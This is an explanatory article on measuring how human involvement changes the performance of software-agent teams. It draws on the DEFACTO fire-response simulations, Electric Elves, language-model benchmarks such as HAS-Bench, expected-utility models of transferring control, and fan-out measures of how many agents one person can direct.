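# Measuring how human involvement changes the performance of agent teams

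## What it means to measure a human's effect on a team of agents

An agent team is two or more software agents or robots working on a shared task. Many such teams work with a person who assigns the work, answers questions, corrects mistakes or approves risky steps. Measuring the human's effect means finding out how much better or worse the team does with that person than the same agents would do without a human. Researchers on disaster response were asking this question by 2005, and researchers are now asking it again about teams of agents built on large language models.

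*The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), for example, describes a program that simulates city fires to train incident commanders, the officers who direct fire crews at a large emergency. In its motivating scenario, which worried the Los Angeles Fire Department, an airliner crashes into a built-up area and starts fires in several places. The fires spread to neighbouring buildings unless engines contain them quickly. Each fire engine has a proxy, software that controls it and coordinates with the other proxies. The proxies can divide the engines among the fires themselves, or they can pass an allocation decision to the commander, who assigns engines by hand using a map of the city and a list of the tasks the proxies have passed on. The score is the number of buildings saved.

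From this description, it is unclear whether the commander helps. A person may judge better than the proxies which fire matters most, but fires keep growing while the list of open decisions gets longer. Schurr and colleagues found in their trials that people sometimes made the team do worse, despite trying hard to help. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had concluded that human involvement always benefits an agent team.

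That July, the same group described the general problem in a conference paper, *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005). They criticized poor interfaces and inflexible rules for passing control between agents and people. They added that current systems "lack tools to analyze the impact of human involvement in agent teams", and called such tools key to flexible autonomy. A designer who cannot estimate how many buildings each arrangement will save has no grounds for giving the commander every allocation rather than a few or none. Nor can the designer include the human by default and assume it will help, since in DEFACTO this sometimes made the team perform worse.

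### The effect as a difference

Human involvement here means anything a person does during the task that can change what the team does: deciding, advising, correcting, approving or vetoing. Writing the instructions beforehand and grading the result afterwards don't count. The agents-alone baseline is the performance of the same agents on the same task with no human involvement. In DEFACTO, this is the score when the proxies make every allocation.

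Adjustable autonomy lies between full human control and none, and lets control over a decision move between agents and humans while the task runs. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) introduced the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned order in which agents and humans get control over a decision. In the paper's notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and the agent decides if the human hasn't answered by then. A strategy can also include steps that allow more time for a decision, such as telling the rest of the team that a meeting will start late.

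Call any complete set of such rules a policy, and write V(π) for the expected performance of the team under policy π. Let π₁ be a policy that includes the human and π₀ one that does not. Then

effect of human involvement = V(π₁) − V(π₀)

A positive number means that the human helps. V is an average because a single run is weak evidence. Chance affects how a fire spreads, and some commanders are quicker or calmer than others. Researchers must average over these differences or hold them fixed, and the result applies only to the conditions they used. An effect measured with one experienced commander may not hold for a novice.

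A human's effect on a team of agents is the team's performance with the human minus the agents' performance alone. Comparisons that include the human working alone measure other things. Augmentation means that the combined team beats the human alone, and synergy means that it beats the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

People who say that human oversight "helps" may have any of three different quantities in mind. One is the total effect just defined, of having a human at all. Another is the marginal effect of giving a human who is already there more control:

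marginal effect = V(π₂) − V(π₁)

where π₂ gives the human more control than π₁ does. The total effect can be large and positive while the marginal effect is negative. A commander who redirects a few engines may save a whole street, and the same commander, made to approve every dispatch, may lose it again through delay.

A human's effect can also mean the effect of one intervention in one run. Suppose the commander moves an engine from a warehouse to a school in the sixth minute. The effect of that order is the final score minus the score the same run would have reached if the engine had stayed at the warehouse. That second score is a counterfactual, an outcome that nobody observed. An average over many runs can't provide it, because a commander who helps on average will still give some orders that lose buildings.

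The total and marginal effects of human involvement differed widely in one recent study. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran language-model agents on the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. The human was a simulated user, meaning another language model played the part. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer systems have long since overtaken, filled both roles. The figures are therefore weak evidence about real people, but they illustrate the arithmetic. On 30 research-planning tasks adapted from a benchmark for teams of agents, the agents succeeded on 13.3% with no human and 66.7% when the simulated user answered their requests, a total effect of 53.3 percentage points. When the user also volunteered information, success rose to 70.0%, a marginal effect of 3.3 points, or one task.

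That one task is a net figure. Eight tasks that had failed now succeeded, and seven that had succeeded now failed, so half of the tasks changed their outcome while the average hardly moved. Researchers call the eight rescued and the seven broken. (The same words apply when the comparison is with no human at all.)

These counts still don't isolate the effect of a single intervention. Wu and colleagues changed several things at once between the two settings: the user supplied prepared information at a fixed turn, the agents' instructions told them to give unsolicited input high priority, and the threshold for asking a human to approve an action was lower. They also ran each task only once in each setting. Some of the 15 changes may come from the volunteered message, some from the altered instructions and some from chance.

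### What happens when nobody is there

Taking the commander away leaves a gap. Somebody or something still has to settle the allocations that the commander would have made, or else they stay unsettled, and the policy π₀ has to specify which. The decisions may pass to the agents. They may follow a fixed default, such as sending the nearest free engine. Or they may go unmade, so that an engine waits at the station for an order that never comes. Take a commander whose team saves 100 buildings on average. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

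| What happens to the commander's decisions | Buildings saved without the commander | Effect of the commander |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies make them | 110 | −10 |
| The nearest free engine goes | 90 | +10 |
| Nobody makes them | 40 | +60 |

The commander is equally good in every row, but the commander's measured effect ranges from harmful to very valuable because the alternative differs. DEFACTO's baseline corresponds to the top row, which is the hardest test for a human when the proxies are competent.

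Scerri and colleagues had already encountered this gap in practice at the University of Southern California, where a system called Electric Elves gave each member of a research group a software assistant named Friday. The assistants rescheduled meetings and found speakers, and asked their users when unsure. In an early version, a Friday that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for the reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room for someone who might not be coming. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another, following a rule it had learned, postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. An unavailable user caused different problems in each version, so any measure of a prompt answer's value would have depended on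 which version was running.

A study also needs to specify what the agents know without the human. In an airline task from HAS-Bench, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flight on the following day, but the agent's starting instructions don't specify the cabin. An agent working alone keeps the original business-class cabin and fails, while one that can ask the customer succeeds. Some of the human's apparent value here comes from supplying a detail that fuller instructions could have included. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested agents on programming tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, and found that interaction with a user improved performance by up to 74% over runs without it. Because nobody supplied the missing details in the runs without interaction, the 74% is a fair measure of how much asking helps when instructions are incomplete, but a poor guide to what a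 person adds otherwise.

Wu and colleagues say that the no-human level has a "clean interpretation" in coding and research, where the goal is available from the start. In retail, telecom and airline service, the customer holds key information, and a bargaining task is not well defined without the bargaining parties. They therefore left those domains out when they compared degrees of human control, but included them in their overall comparison of human against no human.

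Tools raise the same problem as information, and they can change whether the measured effect of adding a human is positive or negative. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates telephone-support tasks in which the agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone, for instance to switch off airplane mode. In its "no-user mode", the agent gets the customer's tools along with its own. Adding the customer back lowers success by around 20 percentage points, because the agent has to talk the customer through steps it could have carried out directly. HAS-Bench took its telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench*, but in its no-human case the customer is inactive and the agent keeps only the tools assigned to it. With that baseline, adding the customer raised GPT-4.1's success from 2% to 9%.

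The two results are not directly comparable because their task selections and scoring differ, but the most likely reason for their opposite signs is a difference in who controls the phone when the customer is absent. Barres and colleagues chose their no-user mode to separate failures of reasoning from failures of communication, and it suits that purpose. A phone company deciding whether to automate its support line needs a different baseline if it has no remote access to its customers' handsets, because it could not offer a service in which an agent controls them. For a decision about deployment, π₀ should be whatever the organisation would actually run without the person.

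### Which kind of performance

V can stand for a mean score, speed, cost or the avoidance of rare harm, and the human's effect may be positive on one of these and negative on another. On the airline tasks in HAS-Bench, adding the simulated user lowered the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed in full from 16.1% to 9.7%, but raised the average partial credit from 46.4 to 56.9 points out of 100. The fall is two tasks out of 31, which could easily be chance, but the example shows how the choice between two reasonable scores can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same runs.

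Studies of human involvement often don't measure how much of the user's time it takes. In the airline booking described above, an agent that could ask for help succeeded, and so did one whose user also volunteered information, but the second conversation took 50% more turns. Both count equally in a success rate. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, calculates how much performance agents gain per question asked, but it assigns no value to the user's time and leaves that to future work. If the user's time isn't counted, ten interruptions that raise the score by one point look like an improvement.

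Rare harm is hard to see in an average. If a commander's approval prevents one disaster in a thousand fires and adds a minute to every dispatch, a trial of 30 fires will almost certainly show the delay but not the benefit. One remedy is to test on tasks chosen because they contain a dangerous step. Wu and colleagues used 35 tasks that include protected actions, which require a person's authorisation, and counted a task as safe if the agent took no such action without approval. Adding a simulated user raised the safety rate for all five models they tested, by 26.9 points on average. The rate rose even for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose overall success rate fell by 0.2 points. Part of the gain follows from the definition of safety, because nobody can give approval under full automation, so any protected action the agent takes counts as unsafe, however sensible it was.

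## Predicting the effect with an expected-utility model

Before the team has run, there are no scores to average, so a designer who wants to know the human's effect has to calculate V(π₁) and V(π₀). DEFACTO's designers did this with expected utility. They listed the possible outcomes of each policy, gave each one a value, weighted the values by the outcomes' probabilities and added them up. They took the method from Electric Elves, where it covered one decision at a time, and adapted it to a team of fire engines with many decisions open at once.

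### One decision

Scerri and colleagues describe a decision with three functions of time. EQ(t) is the expected quality of the decision that a particular person or agent would make at time t. It accounts for the harm mistakes cause, so someone who is nearly always right can still have a low EQ if their rare mistakes are serious. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. W(t) is the team's total loss from waiting until time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline.

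A decision that arrives at time t is worth EQ(t) − W(t). Under the strategy H(T)A, the human has until time T and then the agent decides, so the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no reply by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The integral covers the cases where a reply comes in time, and the remaining term covers the case where none does. Without a human, the agent decides immediately, and the team's expected utility is EQ_A(0) − W(0). Subtracting that from EU gives the predicted effect of asking.

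Suppose that the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 4, that each minute of waiting subtracts 1, and that the agent waits at most five minutes before deciding itself. These values are invented, but the reply times are estimates from Electric Elves: users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on a workstation and an hour to answer a message on a handheld Palm. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, a user at a workstation replies within the limit 63% of the time, and the average wait is 3.2 minutes. The expected utility of asking is 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 4 − 3.2, or about 4.6, which is 0.6 more than if the agent decides immediately. A user with a Palm makes equally good decisions but replies in time only 8% of the time, and the average wait is 4.8 minutes. The expected utility of asking is then about −0.3, which is 4.3 less than if the agent decides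 immediately.

At the workstation, waiting as long as it takes for a reply gives 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than having the agent take the decision back after five minutes. If the costs and the chance of a reply stay steady, the prospects after ten silent minutes are the same as at the start, so if waiting was worthwhile then, it still is. Scerri and colleagues prove this in general terms. Taking the decision back is worthwhile when the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over the agent's, and with steady costs that can't become true later if it was false at the start.

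When colleagues are waiting in a meeting room, each minute of delay does more harm than the one before. Scerri and colleagues therefore assumed that W grows exponentially and calculated the utility of several strategies for Friday, the software assistant in Electric Elves. The units are arbitrary, and the last column is the score for asking with a time limit minus the score for Friday acting alone.

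| Meeting, and where the user is | Friday alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then Friday decides | Effect of asking with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | +27.1 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | +16.6 |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | +16.1 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 0 |

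The values in the trillions come from the exponential curve and are not realistic estimates of the harm from a late meeting, so only their sign is informative. The zero in the bottom row is the lowest value the last column can take, because the calculation assumes that Friday picks the best time limit. If Friday expects no benefit from asking, it can set the limit to zero and decide at once. In this model, then, consulting a human never does harm if the agent chooses the limit well. Harm comes from a badly chosen limit, such as the fixed five minutes of the early Fridays. That limit works well when the user and Friday decide about equally well, but very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as Friday's.

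Friday could also postpone a meeting to give the user more time to reply. A 15-minute postponement carries a fixed penalty but returns the penalty for waiting to its level 15 minutes earlier. This helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, because users who never answer won't use the extra time and those who answer at once don't need it. Scerri and colleagues show that no number of postponements is best in every case, since any number is optimal for some combination of reply times, decision quality and penalties. In a simulation with randomly chosen values and between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

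The equation for a single decision omits the annoyance of being asked for help and, to the extent that EQ_H overrates the user, the harm from wrong answers. Either could make the effect negative even with a perfect time limit. The software that ran on the Fridays accounted for the annoyance by applying a penalty for each contact, with a larger one for a phone message than for a dialog box. It did not account for wrong answers, because the researchers assumed that any user who replied was right.

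For each meeting, that software used a Markov decision process, a table of 2,800 possible situations with the best action for each, worked out by looking ahead at what might follow. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling, the number of situations in which Friday consulted its user rose and then fell. Friday needed the user's judgement most when the penalty was moderate, because its mistakes matter little when the penalty is low, and when the penalty is very high it can safely leave the meeting where it is.

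The strategies that the software chose matched the model's predictions almost exactly, apart from some postponements at the start. Both calculations used the same estimates of reply times, qualities and costs, which the researchers had set themselves, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. It confirms that the software did what the model recommends. Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the serious mistakes of the earlier version. But the researchers didn't schedule comparable meetings with Fridays that never consulted anyone, so there is no measured effect to compare with the predicted +27.1.

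### Many decisions at once

A fire commander faces a long list of decisions, and several engines can act while the commander is still thinking about the first. In 2005, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The Future of Disaster Response*, extended the model to a team of identical agents that work on many tasks at the same time and share one human. They wrote equations for three strategies:

- A_T: the agent team keeps every decision.
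- H: every decision goes to the human immediately.
- A_T H: the agents try first, and the human gets what they fail to decide.

The derivation starts from the integral for one agent and one task. Schurr and colleagues divide time into T steps, sum over all tasks and agents, and assume that each agent makes exactly one decision of the same quality in every step. The reply probabilities then drop out because each agent is certain to decide in every step. With n agents and decision quality q, the team's utility is nq per step.

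Waiting costs change their form as well. The team loses one unit in every step for each task that is still open. This doesn't follow from the original formula by algebra, since that formula charged each decision for its own delay, but it is a reasonable way to describe fires, where an unattended building goes on burning. If there are K tasks at the start, K − nt are open after t steps, and in slightly rearranged notation the value of the agents-only strategy is

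V(A_T) = Σ (t = 1 to T) [nq − (K − nt)]

Putting a human in charge alters three terms. The quality rises to q_H, because Schurr and colleagues take the human to be more likely to make the right strategic choice. The human is slower and starts only at step t_H, so for t_H − 1 steps nobody decides anything and all K tasks incur the penalty. And the human can direct only m of the n agents. The number m grows with the size of the team, but it always stays below n and below a ceiling B, which stands for the limits of human attention. B was a hypothesis here, though other researchers have measured such limits. Together these changes give

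V(H) = −K(t_H − 1) + Σ (t = t_H to T) [m q_H − (K − m(t − t_H))]

For the mixed strategy, the agents work alone until the human is ready, and then the human takes over:

V(A_T H) = Σ (t = 1 to t_H − 1) [nq − (K − nt)] + Σ (t = t_H to T) [m q_H − (K − n − m(t − t_H))]

Schurr and colleagues plotted the three values for teams of two to ten agents and for four kinds of user, combining a high or low q_H with a high or low B. Better decision-making (a higher q_H) makes the curves for the human strategies steeper while the team is small, and a higher ceiling (B) keeps them rising for longer. Even when both are high, which the researchers regarded as the expected case, the curve for A_T H flattens out and the line for the agents alone eventually crosses it.

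### An example with four agents and with ten

A numerical example shows how this crossing happens. There are 50 tasks and five time steps, agent quality is 5, and human quality is 10. The human is ready at step 2 and can direct three agents in a team of four, or four in a team of ten, which is consistent with a ceiling B of 5.

Four agents on their own earn 4 × 5 = 20 points in the first step. They complete four tasks and leave 46 open, so the step is worth 20 − 46 = −26. Each later step has four fewer open tasks than the one before, so it is worth four points more.

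If the human decides everything, step 1 has a utility of −50 because no task gets done. In step 2, three agents make decisions worth 10 each, but 50 tasks still count as open, so the utility is 30 − 50 = −20. Each later step scores three points more than the one before it.

Under the mixed strategy the agents do their usual first step for −26. The human then takes over a list of 46 tasks, and step 2 is worth 30 − 46 = −16. The same arithmetic for both team sizes gives:

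| Step | A_T, 4 agents | H, 4 agents | A_T H, 4 agents | A_T, 10 agents | H, 10 agents | A_T H, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −26 | −50 | −26 | 10 | −50 | 10 |
| 2 | −22 | −20 | −16 | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −18 | −17 | −13 | 30 | −6 | 4 |
| 4 | −14 | −14 | −10 | 40 | −2 | 8 |
| 5 | −10 | −11 | −7 | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | **−90** | **−112** | **−72** | **150** | **−66** | **34** |

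In the small team, the mixed strategy does best, and the effect of human involvement is −72 − (−90) = +18. In the large team, the agents do best alone, and the same human using the same strategy has an effect of 34 − 150 = −116. Giving the human everything does worse than leaving the agents alone in both the small and large teams, with effects of −22 and −216 respectively.

This happens because, from step 2 onwards, four well-directed agents earn 40 points a step, while ten undirected agents earn 50 and clear the list two and a half times as fast. Extra agents increase the value of A_T without limit, but once m is close to B they add very little to the value of the strategies that involve a human.

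### Where the equations go wrong

Under the equation for A_T H, the other six engines earn no points and close no tasks for the rest of the run once the human takes over at t_H. That doesn't match the strategy as Schurr and colleagues describe it, in which the agents pass on only the decisions they can't make themselves.

If the undirected engines keep deciding at their usual quality of 5, the ten engines together earn 4 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 70 points a step from step 2 and close ten tasks instead of four. The total for A_T H rises from 34 to 190, above the agents' 150. In the team of four, one extra engine keeps working and the total rises from −72 to −46. The mixed strategy now wins at both sizes, by 44 points in the small team and 40 in the large one. With these numbers, the winner changed between team sizes only because the undirected engines were idle.

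The comparison favours the agents even if the tasks on the human's list are exactly those the agents could not decide. That assumption would defend the original equation, because spare engines would have nothing to do. But the agents could not decide those tasks under A_T either, and the equation for A_T assumes that they work through all 50 without difficulty.

The model also has smaller accounting errors. When the agents work alone, a task stops counting toward the penalty in the step in which it is decided, but under the human strategies it stops counting one step later. Correcting this in the mixed strategy would add 12 points for the small team and 16 for the large one, too little to change which strategy wins in either. The equation also credits the agents with only one round of work before the handover, however late the handover is, which is right for t_H = 2 but wrong for any later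 handover.

The penalty also goes wrong when a team can finish more tasks than exist. In the example, ten agents finish exactly 50 tasks in five steps, which clears the list. Twelve agents would "finish" 60, leaving −10 open, and subtracting a negative penalty adds ten points to the team's score. The agents would also earn quality points for ten decisions about fires that don't exist. Strategies that clear the list quickly gain most from this, so the fault again inflates the value of large teams without a human. Setting the minimum penalty at zero and giving no credit for decisions once the list is empty would fix this.

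With all of these repairs, the difference between A_T H and A_T in each step after the handover is m(q_H − q) as long as enough tasks are left, which is positive whenever the human is the better judge. The repaired model can't predict that such a human will lower the team's performance without a further assumption. Perhaps engines really do stand idle while they wait for orders, or a busy commander's decisions get worse, or the commander takes tasks that the agents would have handled sooner. Only a trial can check these claims about people and software.

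### The trial with three volunteers

For their experiment, Schurr and colleagues connected DEFACTO to RoboCup Rescue, a simulator of a city after a disaster, and asked three volunteers to help the fire engines save as many buildings as possible. Each volunteer used the strategies H, A_T H and AH. AH is an individual version of the mixed strategy, in which every agent acts for itself and passes the human any task it can't perform immediately. The volunteers had 4, 6 or 10 engines, and did three runs for each combination of strategy and team size. Each run lasted 15 minutes, so the 27 runs and two hours of practice took each person about nine hours. The fires started in the same places every time, and the volunteers used the flat map and the task list without DEFACTO's 3D view of the city. For comparison, the researchers also ran the agents alone, and the agents saved 50 buildings with four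 engines.

The strategies that included a person did better than the agents alone with four engines, but with ten, the agents alone beat all three of those strategies for two of the three volunteers. Under AH, volunteer 3's team saved somewhat more buildings than the agents alone when it had four engines, but fewer when it had more. The order of the human strategies also varied. With four engines, all three volunteers did better under A_T H than under H, but AH sometimes did better than A_T H, even though the researchers had designed A_T H for teams.

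So far this agrees with the predicted curves, in which human strategies start ahead and the agents later overtake them. The results for six engines don't agree, because for volunteers 2 and 3 the team saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four under both AH and A_T H. The agents alone continued to improve over the same range, and the mixed teams recovered with ten engines.

The equation for A_T H can't produce such a dip. Every term that contains n or m increases with it, so a bigger team always has a higher predicted value unless the human directs fewer engines than before. This is true for any B, t_H and q_H, as long as q_H stays fixed when the team grows, as Schurr and colleagues assumed when they drew their curves. A lower q_H could explain the dip if a person makes worse decisions with six engines to watch than with four, but it wouldn't explain why ten engines weren't worse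 still. The researchers left the cause for later work.

The dip could also be due to chance. Each point on their graphs is an average of three runs, and they report no measure of how much the runs varied. Two people showed the dip, each under two strategies, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out. Practice may also matter, because the volunteers fought the same fires 27 times and the paper doesn't give the order in which they tried the strategies. Someone who did the six-engine runs early, before learning where the fires spread, might show the same dip.

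Three people are enough to show that a human can make an agent team worse, but too few to estimate how often this happens or how large the loss is among real incident commanders. In an April 2005 report on DEFACTO as a training tool, Schurr and colleagues called their experiments "preliminary".

### Predicting a particular person's effect

If people differ this much, a designer needs q_H for the individual who will be in charge. Schurr and colleagues suggest an easy way to estimate it. The person commands a small team, say four engines, under the strategy H, and the designer infers the person's decision quality by comparing the team's score with the agents' score alone. A high q_H justifies keeping the human involved in larger teams, up to the size at which the limit on the person's attention means the agents perform better alone.

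A score from a small team mixes several quantities together. In the four-engine example above, a human with quality 10 who directs three engines scores −112, and so does a human with quality 15.75 who directs only two. If the second person can't direct more than two engines in any team, the two people will score −66 and −112 with ten engines, a difference that the four-engine result would not have revealed. Results in large teams depend heavily on B, and a four-engine test provides very little information about it.

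Records of the test runs could show when the first order came and how many engines received orders. This would give direct estimates of t_H and m, leaving only q_H to infer from the score. A more demanding check would be to fit the model to each volunteer's results with four engines and then predict the results with six and ten. The published comparison covers only the shapes of the curves. It doesn't convert utility into buildings saved, so it doesn't measure how far off the predictions were, and the dip suggests that for six engines they would have been wrong even about the direction of change.

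### Adding disagreement between the human and the agents

In all of these equations the human is the better judge, and damage can come only from delay and idle engines. *RIAACT*, a short 2008 paper by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, drops that assumption. A commander sees the whole city but can't get accurate, timely information about what every engine sees around it, so some orders will be wrong for reasons that an agent on the spot can detect. Earlier planning methods had treated a human decision as final. The three researchers concluded from the DEFACTO trials that a team should neither blindly accept nor blindly reject every order.

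Their model follows one team decision through seven possible states. In two of them, the agents or the human hold the decision but haven't made it yet. In four more, one side has decided and the other agrees or disagrees. In the last, the task is finished. The four possible actions are to transfer the decision to the other side, make it, execute it, or try to resolve a disagreement before executing it. The model counts a human decision as a disagreement if the agents expect it to reduce the team's reward substantially. If they don't know enough to object, it counts as agreement, so a bad order that no agent recognises as bad is executed as before.

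Resolving an inconsistency takes an uncertain amount of time, and a decision is worth nothing unless the team carries it out before the deadline, so timing matters more than it did in the DEFACTO equations. Coarse time steps can miss the last moment when an action is worthwhile, while fine steps create so many states that the calculation becomes too slow. RIAACT therefore treats time as continuous. For each state, it calculates the expected value of every action as a curve over the time remaining, and the team switches actions where the curves cross.

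In one example with six agents, resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. When the human holds the decision, the best policy is for the human to decide if more than 3.6 seconds remain, and otherwise to hand the decision to the agents, who decide faster but less well. When the agents hold it, they should transfer it to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain. If the agents have decided and the human disagrees, they should try to resolve the disagreement if at least 14.8 seconds remain. One of the rewards used in this example is probably a misprint. The paper gives a reward of 7.5 buildings for a human decision that the agents dispute and 6 for one they accept. With those figures, resolving a disputed human decision could only lower the reward, yet the published policies include resolving such disputes.

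Schurr and colleagues then tested the method in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated human. In each run, the human had already given an order that the agents disputed, and the fires got out of control after 8.7 seconds. The team either accepted every disputed order, as earlier systems did, rejected every one, or followed the RIAACT policy, which chooses between resolving the dispute and carrying out the order. The researchers tested five settings for how long resolving takes and averaged 50 runs for each. The RIAACT policy saved more buildings than either fixed rule in all five.

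Its advantage shrank as resolving became slower. When resolving takes three seconds on average, give or take one, it almost always finishes before the deadline. At twelve seconds, give or take two, it would finish in time only about 5% of the time. The gain was smallest in that setting but still statistically significant (p = 0.016). In this version, a team that has begun to resolve a dispute can't stop, so it may reach the deadline with nothing decided. A further version in 2009 made the action interruptible, so the team can stop at any moment and carry out one of the decisions it already has.

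These results come from testing a rule for handling disputes, with a program acting as the commander. They also depend on the researchers' choice to make the agents' objections useful half the time. Fixed rules for accepting or rejecting orders do worst at that rate, since neither can be right much more than half the time. If the agents' objections were sound only one time in ten, accepting every order would do the team little harm, and most of the time spent resolving disputes would be wasted.

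## Limits on how many agents one person can direct

DEFACTO's equations include a ceiling B on the number of fire engines one commander can direct, but its designers assumed values for B instead of measuring it. Two years earlier, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) had proposed a way to estimate such a limit from two durations. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand one agent's situation, decide what it should do and give the instruction. Neglect time is how long the agent then works acceptably without attention. Together they give the fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct at once.

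"Acceptably" means above a minimum level of performance that the researcher chooses. Olsen and Goodrich's example is a simple robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. Its neglect time ends when its progress towards the goal falls below the minimum. A lower minimum lengthens the neglect time and so raises the fan-out, though each robot may then do worse work. Slowing the robot down also raises both, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

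### The basic formula

An agent that alternates between attention and neglect takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

where IT is interaction time and NT is neglect time. If all the agents are alike and the person deals with one at a time, the fractions can't add up to more than 1. The largest number of agents is therefore

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = 1 + NT / IT

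If each agent has a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, it takes up 30 seconds of a 150-second cycle, or 20% of the person's time, so the fan-out is 5. After attending to one agent, the person spends 30 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 120 seconds run out.

Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* used a slightly different formula, FO = AT / IT. Activity time, AT, runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. If the robot keeps working while the person interacts with it, AT is 150 seconds in the example and FO is again 5. If the robot stands still during the interaction, AT is 120 seconds and FO is 4. The person can look after five robots in either case, but in the second case only four are moving at any moment.

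Olsen and Wood changed the formula because neglect time was hard to measure. They had put a simulated robot in a random place, given it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than the times people actually left robots alone. Users redirected the robot early when they saw a dead end coming, and they gave it short journeys because they didn't trust it with long ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, similarly criticises the older models for mixing the robot's capability with the human's behaviour and for making predictions that are too optimistic. It splits neglect time into two components, one of which measures the robot's capability alone.

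A researcher can also measure fan-out without the formula, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. This takes many trials, and performance may level off for a reason unrelated to the person's attention. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot won't help, even if the person could direct more. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation.

### Adding waiting time

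An agent that needs help doesn't always get it immediately. It may wait in a queue while the person deals with other agents, or it may wait because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these delays to the prediction for people who supervise unmanned aircraft. If WT is the waiting time per interaction, the extended formula is

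FO = 1 + NT / (IT + WT)

In the example, 30 seconds of waiting per interaction doubles the time counted for each agent from 30 seconds to 60. While one agent works alone for 120 seconds, the person can handle two others instead of four, so the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.

This reasoning holds if waiting also takes up the person's time, as it does when they search several screens for the agent that has stopped, but it doesn't hold if the agents wait in a queue. An agent that queues for 30 seconds has a cycle of 180 seconds and still needs only 30 seconds of attention, so one person could serve six agents. On average, four would be working, one would be getting attention and one would be waiting. The result of 3 is then a cautious limit for work in which waiting does harm, not the number of agents that gets the most work done. Cummings and Mitchell were concerned with this kind of work and warned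 that waiting could lead to a system failure.

Queues also get longer as the team grows, so a designer can't measure waiting time with three agents and use it to predict what happens with ten. A simulation has to estimate the waiting time at each team size.

In simulations of identical aircraft with independent tasks, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Cummings and Mitchell found that most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Delays from this cause reduced capacity by 36% even under management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects.

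More autonomy can make such delays worse. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, asked 16 people to guide a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They sometimes steered it directly and sometimes set a path for it to follow. Without an alarm, they took significantly longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it had been following a path, because it needed less attention and they had turned to the arithmetic. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

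### Predicting how well the team will do

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep above a minimum level of performance, but not how well the team will perform. To predict team performance, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, measured two curves for each type of robot. One shows how the robot's performance falls while the person neglects it, and the other shows how it recovers while the person interacts with it. Thirteen people drove simulated robots while the software forced them to turn away at intervals, either to a second robot or to arithmetic problems. From the curves, the researchers calculated a robot's average performance depending on how long and how often a person attended to it.

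Their algorithm tries every combination of these attention patterns across the team, discards those that need more than 100% of the person's time, and picks the one with the highest average performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three robots reaches 90% of its best performance with half of the person's time, 70% with a quarter and 50% with a tenth. Giving half to each of two robots would leave nothing for the third. The best allocation gives one robot half and the others a quarter each, for a predicted average of about 77%. Unlike the basic fan-out formula, the algorithm can handle teams that mix different kinds of robots, because it adds up a separate demand for each robot.

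In the test, 23 people each directed three simulated robots that had to collect nine goals in a maze. Some robots needed an instruction for the next junction, while others found their own way to a marker on the map. The predictions were close in all but the most complex mazes, where teams with two or three robots that needed junction instructions finished much faster than predicted.

Goodrich and colleagues later explained why. The model assumes that the operator guides each robot to its own goal and visits the robots in turn, but in the hardest mazes the robots needed help too often for this to work. The operators instead spread the robots around the maze and guided whichever one was near a goal, a strategy the researchers called a "zone defense". It worked because any robot could collect any goal, which meant that the robots' tasks were not independent, although the model assumes they are.

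When tasks depend on each other, a team may also perform poorly even if each agent does well individually. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, eleven people directed three robots that chased three opponents. Two robots had to reach an opponent together to catch it, which an average of individual scores does not measure. The autonomy settings that best kept at least one robot near an opponent were not always best for finishing the game quickly.

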